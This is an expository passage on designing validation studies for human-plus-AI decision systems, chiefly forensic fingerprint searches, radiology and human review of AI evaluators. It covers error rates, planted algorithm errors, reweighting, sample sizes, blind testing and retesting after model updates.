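An evaluator can also agree with people almost always and still miss most of the cases that matter. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked whether AI models could replace the people who check a benchmark's labels. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which the benchmark's creators consider better English. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges preferred the sentence the creators considered better, so the label was questionable.

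When three AI models had to choose a sentence from each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs. A panel of five people agreed with the majority of the other judges on 93.4%. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the questionable labels, while a single person found 47%. About 95% of the labels were sound, so a program that approved every label would also have agreed with people about 95% of the time. All the models accepted a label that treats "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", although half of the human judges chose the second sentence.

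With only 19 questionable labels, these detection rates are uncertain. Tang and Qu had planned in advance to test whether the best AI checker was worse than a panel of three people, and the result was inconclusive. They have much stronger evidence that the AI checkers tend to reject sound items that other language models get wrong. They combined the English pairs with 1,693 pairs in Quebec French and tested ten other language models on them. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main AI checker had flagged than on those it had accepted. The gap appeared for all ten models and with every AI checker, and it was 13.4 points in a further test in Dutch.

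Removing the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In French, only 85 of the 426 pairs the checker removed had questionable labels. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the filtered benchmark could still show which model was best, but it made all of them look closer to human judgement than they were.

The AI checkers tended to object to the labels of items that other models also got wrong, much as AI evaluators on a panel tend to err on the same items. A developer who used an AI model to clean up a calibration set could therefore remove the items that would have revealed the evaluator's mistakes. The measured sensitivity and specificity would then be too high, and any correction based on them would be too small.

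## A validation study for a human-plus-AI system, step by step

A validation study of a human-plus-AI system has to test the person and the algorithm together, because separate tests can't measure how often the person corrects the algorithm's wrong answers or changes its right ones to wrong ones. The table sets out one design. Its last column distinguishes practices that researchers or laboratories already use from extensions, which are based on the evidence about people and algorithms but have been tried less.

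| Step | What researchers do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the model version, interface, instructions and user group | Established for laboratory methods, extended here to the model and its display |
| 2 | Define the permitted answers and the error formula in advance | Established |
| 3 | Sample users and items from real work, with close non-matches | Established as advice, rarely achieved |
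| 4 | Test the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together | Established in medicine, an extension in forensic science |
| 5 | Add items on which the algorithm is wrong, then reweight | Extension |
| 6 | Repeat some items | Established |
| 7 | Vary irrelevant context at random | Established in bias experiments, an extension in error-rate studies |
| 8 | Insert blind items into live work | Established in a few laboratories |
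| 9 | Report every answer and every gap, by user and subgroup | Established as advice |

### Fixing the method and the scoring

A laboratory first writes down its full procedure, including the model version and settings. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, ask for written protocols that also cover conflicts between the user's judgement and the algorithm's output. For a search system, the laboratory needs a frozen copy of the database. If a vendor won't freeze its model, researchers can run the same few items through it every day and pause the study if the output changes.

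Choosing users for the study includes deciding how much practice they should have had with the system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Either way, a study of people in their first week with a system could be a poor guide to how they will use it a year later.

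Before anyone judges an item, the researchers should publish the permitted answers, the error formula, the planned analysis and the result that would count as a pass. OSAC's *Human Factors in Validation and Performance Testing of Forensic Science* (2020) recommends this kind of pre-registration because researchers who have seen the data may change their hypotheses or report only some findings. It also advises involving experts with no stake in the outcome and keeping the expected answers from staff who deal with participants.

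For a forensic system, the main measure could be the share of nonmated pairs that end in a false identification, with inconclusive answers counted in the denominator. That rate is not enough by itself. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validation in Forensic Science* that a method with two possible answers needs two rates to describe it fully, and each additional answer requires two more. A system that can identify, exclude or call a pair inconclusive therefore needs four: the shares of identifications and exclusions among mated pairs, and the same shares among nonmated pairs.

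### Users, items and arms

Ideally, researchers pick users at random from the people who do the work, and record how many decline. The items should cover the range of quality in real work. OSAC prefers items made for the study, because their source is certain. It adds that samples from unrelated cases can help measure false identifications, since they almost certainly have different sources. Researchers can find close non-matches by searching the real database, as in the fingerprint studies.

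Medical researchers already compare the three arms. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) re-analyses an experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions that varied AI help and access to the patient's history. It compares the AI's own estimate with those of radiologists with and without its help, and applies a fixed penalty whenever a radiologist takes part. A laboratory could do the same, because involving a person is worthwhile only if the errors they prevent matter more than the time they spend.

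In some medical studies, each person does the task both with and without the AI, taking a break in between. The pathologists in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) did this without knowing the study's hypotheses. The break reduces the risk that people remember items, but it also gives them time to drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants did not return for the second session 28 days later. A forensic study with hundreds of items can avoid the break by giving each user different items with and without the AI, and rotating the items between users.

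A small extra study arm could show what happens when the algorithm fails completely. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) describes such a test for scoring spine images in clinical trials. With the AI as a supporting reader, about 60% of patients' images needed a second human reader, compared with 100% without it. When the researchers replaced the AI's scores with random numbers, the cost rose to that of using human readers alone. Failing this way is safe, provided that the final scores stay as accurate.

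### Planting the algorithm's errors

If an algorithm errs on 2% of items, a test with 1,000 items from ordinary work contains only 20 of its mistakes. If a person catches ten of them, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. Showing the same items to 100 people gives 2,000 observations, but still covers only 20 different mistakes.

Researchers can collect more real errors by running the algorithm on a large pool of items with known answers and keeping those it gets wrong. At an error rate of 2%, they would need about 5,000 items to find 100 errors. Reversing the algorithm's correct answers takes less work, but the resulting errors may be much easier to spot than real ones.

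The study then contains too many errors, so the researchers have to reweight the results:

weight of an item = share of such items in real work / share in the test

Suppose the algorithm is wrong on 6% of the test items instead of the natural 2%. Users accept half of its wrong answers and overturn 3% of its right ones, so their error rate in the test is 5.8%. Each item the algorithm got wrong should count for 2/6, or 0.33, and every other item for 98/94, or 1.04. The reweighted error rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 3%, or 3.9%. This is almost twice the algorithm's own error rate, so on this measure the laboratory would do better to accept the algorithm's answers.

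Reweighting can't correct for a change in behaviour. Someone who sees a wrong answer every 17 items may trust the algorithm less than someone who sees one every 50. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning users to a set with 2% wrong answers or a set with 10%. If the two groups accept wrong answers at clearly different rates, the group with the natural frequency is the better guide, even though its results are less precise.

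### Repeats, irrelevant context and blind items

Five hidden repeats per user would be enough to measure repeatability. With 97 users, that gives 485 repeated decisions, so the researchers could estimate a repeat rate of 90% to within about three percentage points. *QICOM* (2026) outlines a similar plan for judging medical images, with four hidden repeats alongside 24 cases. Users' second answers should not count towards the error rate, because they add no new items.

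To test for contextual bias, researchers can attach an irrelevant fact, such as a confession, to a random half of the items and swap the halves between users. Any effect on false positives is hard to detect because they are so rare. In Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners, a small drop in the decision threshold doubles the false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.30% and raises correct identifications from 64% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in false positives, a study needs about 15,600 independent nonmated decisions with the context and as many without it. The same chance of detecting the rise in correct identifications requires only about 1,400 mated decisions with the context and 1,400 without it. Researchers should therefore look for the effect in mated pairs, although this works only if context moves the threshold in the same way for both kinds of pair.

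The Houston laboratory's programme shows how to mix test items into live work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts in six disciplines completed 901 blind cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 of them as tests. For fingerprints, the laboratory entered five sets of staff members' prints in the local database under false names, so that an ordinary search could find them.

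Results from open tests may still carry over to practice. Karpinsky and colleagues found that dog-and-handler teams performed about as well in realistic scenarios as in certification exercises. But the teams knew that both were tests, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of being watched.

### How many decisions the study needs

Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2017), in *Black Box and White Box Forensic Examiner Evaluations*, list the measurement of rare events among the details that make these studies harder than they seem. If a study finds no errors, an upper bound of 0.1% on the false positive rate requires about 3,000 independent nonmated decisions. But decisions by the same user are correlated, so by the design-effect formula

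number of users = 3,000 × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

where m is the number of nonmated decisions per user and r is the correlation between errors by the same user.

| Decisions per user | Total if r = 0.02 | Users | Total if r = 0.05 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 5,300 | 134 | about 8,900 | 222 |
| 80 | about 7,700 | 97 | about 14,900 | 186 |
| 200 | about 14,900 | 75 | about 32,900 | 165 |

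Each extra decision per user helps less than the one before. However many decisions each user makes, the study needs at least 3,000 × r users, which is 60 if r is 0.02 and 150 if r is 0.05. The 2025 fingerprint study suggests that the correlation, r, is about 0.05. A small pilot can't settle the value because it will probably contain no false positives, so a cautious planner would use 0.05.

The study also needs many different pairs. If ten users judge each pair, 7,700 decisions cover about 770 nonmated pairs, roughly five times as many as in the 2025 study.

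Even an accurate system can easily miss a target that allows no errors. A system with a true false positive rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making 3,000 independent decisions without an error. A laboratory could aim instead for an upper bound of 0.5% and allow up to six errors in 2,400 independent decisions. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, about the rate of the examiners in the 2025 study, would then pass about four times out of five. With 80 decisions per user and a correlation of 0.02, this design needs about 6,200 decisions from 78 users. Swofford and colleagues say that no general minimum exists, because the right amount of data depends on what the laboratory has to show.

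### A fingerprint examiner with a search system

In a study of fingerprint searches, the natural unit is the whole search. The researchers add test donors' prints to the frozen database, but only for half of the latent prints. The examiner encodes each latent print, runs the search, works through the candidates and identifies the source, the wrong person or nobody.

No examiner can search millions of prints by eye, so the person-alone arm needs a substitute. Researchers can give examiners the same 20 candidates in random order and without scores, which shows how the ranking and scores affect them. In the algorithm-alone arm, the system reports its top candidate if that candidate's score exceeds a preset threshold. A list counts as an algorithm error if it omits the donor or ranks someone else above them.

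Suppose the laboratory wants to show that fewer than 1% of searches without the donor end in a false identification. If no errors occur, it needs about 300 independent searches, or about 410 if each examiner does 20 and the correlation between searches by the same examiner is 0.02. That would take only 21 examiners, but a group that small could easily miss a rare error-prone examiner. Recruiting 65 examiners for five searches each would be better.

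The scoring rule matters as much as the sample size. Houston's laboratory recorded a blind case as satisfactory if the donor was missing from the search's candidate list, because the examiner had done nothing wrong. That is reasonable for judging the examiner, but a study of the human-plus-AI system has to count the same search as a miss, since the true source was in the database and nobody found it.

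### A reviewer who checks an AI evaluator

When a reviewer checks an AI evaluator, the unit of study is one answer, and the system's final verdict is pass or fail. Passing a wrong answer is equivalent to a false identification. The ground truth can come from mechanical checks or from several experts, who should be able to record that either verdict would be reasonable. In the person-alone arm, the reviewer grades answers without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Running the combined arm with and without the evaluator's stated reasons would show whether the reasons help reviewers catch errors or only make the verdicts more persuasive.

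The researchers must also include the answers that no reviewer sees. Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and passes 20 of the wrong ones. If reviewers check only the answers that failed, they will see none of those 20. If they also check a random tenth of the passes, they will see about two, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 18 wrong answers in place.

The planted errors should include omissions, which evaluators find especially hard to detect. To randomize the context, researchers can label some answers as coming from a well-known model and others as coming from an unknown one.

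A company with 40 reviewers can test all of them. It then doesn't need to generalise from a sample of users, so it doesn't need to correct for clustering by user. Each reviewer would judge 75 wrong answers, for a total of 3,000. At three minutes per answer, this would take each person under four hours, or about twice as long with an equal number of right answers mixed in. The results would not cover new recruits.

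### Acting on the results

In June 2025, a working group of firearms examiners and researchers made 14 unanimous recommendations based on the bullet study by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (NIST, *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study*, 2025). Most would suit a human-plus-AI system with little change.

The study's researchers and the working group both warn against quoting a single overall error rate. Anyone who cites the study should name the guns, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets, state which answers the denominator includes, and note that examiners differ. A validation study for a human-plus-AI system should likewise report results by type of item and by whether the algorithm was right. Swofford and colleagues recommend recording each test's output and circumstances so that others can regroup the data to resemble a particular case. *QICOM* accounts for missing answers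 by using the list of assigned items as the denominator for completeness.

Results by user matter because averages can hide large differences in how often people override the AI. Some of the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to override the AI.

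In the bullet study, two participants made more than half of the false identifications, but the study was anonymous, so no laboratory could retrain them. The working group wants laboratories to look for examiners with unusual patterns, including too many inconclusive answers, and to act on what they find. To make this possible, a laboratory that validates its own system could give each user a code that only a quality manager can trace. Users who know they can be traced might be more cautious than usual, which is another reason to include blind items.

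The working group also wants a second examiner to verify every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, with at least some checks done blind. Examiners should not choose their own verifiers, and verifiers should record their conclusions before any discussion. Only 12% of the participants said their agencies always required blind verification. No second examiner in the study repeated a false identification. This suggests that blind checks would catch most of them, although on average only 2.3 examiners saw each set of bullets. When the first examiner uses an algorithm, the verifier should see neither the examiner's conclusion nor the algorithm's answer, because an error by the algorithm could mislead both people.

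The working group also recommends that laboratories keep count of disagreements between examiners and verifiers. Software can automatically count disagreements between a user and an algorithm. A sudden drop may be an early sign that users have stopped checking the algorithm's answers.

When errors concentrate in one situation, a laboratory can write a rule for it. The working group recommends specific guidelines for exclusions when two bullets are of different types, since such comparisons often misled examiners. A laboratory could similarly stop its users from relying on an algorithm for items of a kind the algorithm often gets wrong. The recommendations don't give an error rate above which an examiner or a method should stop. For a human-plus-AI system, the laboratory should choose that limit before it sees the results.

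### When to test again

Swofford and colleagues describe validation as a continuing process, especially for methods that rely on software or web services with routine updates. Repeating a full study for every update isn't feasible, because a commercial language model may have a successor within months and the latest fingerprint study took years.

Under a less demanding rule, the laboratory keeps its test items and reruns the algorithm on all of them after each change, which takes very little effort. It retests people only where the change alters what they would see.

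| Change | Rerun the algorithm | Retest people |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or settings | On all stored items | On items where the output changed, plus a sample of the rest |
| New display, or a new rule for disagreements | No | On a new set of items in the combined arm |
| Larger database or a new kind of item | On newly collected items | On the new items, including new close non-matches |
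| No known change | On a few items every day | On a small sample each year |

The algorithm's average error rate is a poor guide to whether people need retesting. Suppose an old version gets 60 of 2,000 stored items wrong and users catch half of these errors, which leaves 30. A new version corrects 45 of the 60 but makes 25 new errors, so it gets 40 items wrong. If users still catch half of the 15 old errors but only a tenth of the unfamiliar new ones, about 30 errors remain, so the system as a whole is no more accurate even though the algorithm makes a third fewer errors.

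The laboratory includes a sample of unchanged items because users may trust a new version more, even where its answers are the same. The yearly test checks for gradual changes in users, like the radiologists' growing acceptance of the AI's findings. The laboratory should also replace some stored items each year, because developers may tune a model on them and they will resemble real work less closely over time.

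### Cost, and the case for monitoring instead

Suppose that each of 97 users judges 80 nonmated and 20 mated pairs with the algorithm, 25 pairs without it and five repeats. At 15 minutes per comparison, they would need about 3,150 hours in total, or more than a year and a half of one examiner's full-time work. If a quarter of users dropped out, as in the study with the 28-day break, the researchers would have to recruit 130. Few laboratories could run such a study alone. Swofford and colleagues suggest that laboratories share plans, items and results, although shared results apply only to laboratories that use the method in the same way. Swofford and Champod separate the main validation from a smaller local check that the system works with a laboratory's own staff and procedures.

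Many laboratories might do better to skip the large study and insert blind items continuously. A controlled study measures one version of a system, used by people who know they are being tested, while blind items measure the current version in ordinary use, even as the model and its users change. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that blind items can also supply the error rates that courts expect. According to OSAC, internal quality-control checks generally don't need the ethics review that US rules require for much federally funded research on people.

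Supplies for blind testing can be inexpensive. Houston's laboratory spent $20 on them for fingerprint cases in 2018, compared with $6,060 on commercial proficiency tests for its fingerprint examiners. Staff time costs more, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time people.

Blind items can provide the arms of a controlled study. Software can hide the algorithm's answer on some items and show a wrong answer on others. This would be unacceptable in a real case, but on a test item it harms nobody if staff intercept the result before anyone acts on it. Neuman and colleagues report that the Houston laboratory hoped to use blind cases to evaluate a 3D imaging instrument.

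Monitoring detects large increases in the error rate quickly and small ones very slowly. At ten blind items a month, Houston's target for fingerprint comparisons in 2018, an update that raised the error rate to 20% would have an 89% chance of causing at least one error in the first month. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 items, or two and a half years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. CSAFE reports that the Houston laboratory inserted 376 prints over two years, and at that pace it would take 16 years to reach 3,000.

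Monitoring alone is therefore sensible for a company whose reviewers check thousands of AI verdicts a day, as long as it can reverse mistakes later. It is too slow for a single forensic laboratory, where one false identification can put someone in prison. Laboratories that use the same search system and procedure could share one controlled study and then pool their blind test results. If 20 laboratories each inserted 10 test prints a month, they would reach 3,000 in 15 months, before any allowance for clustering.
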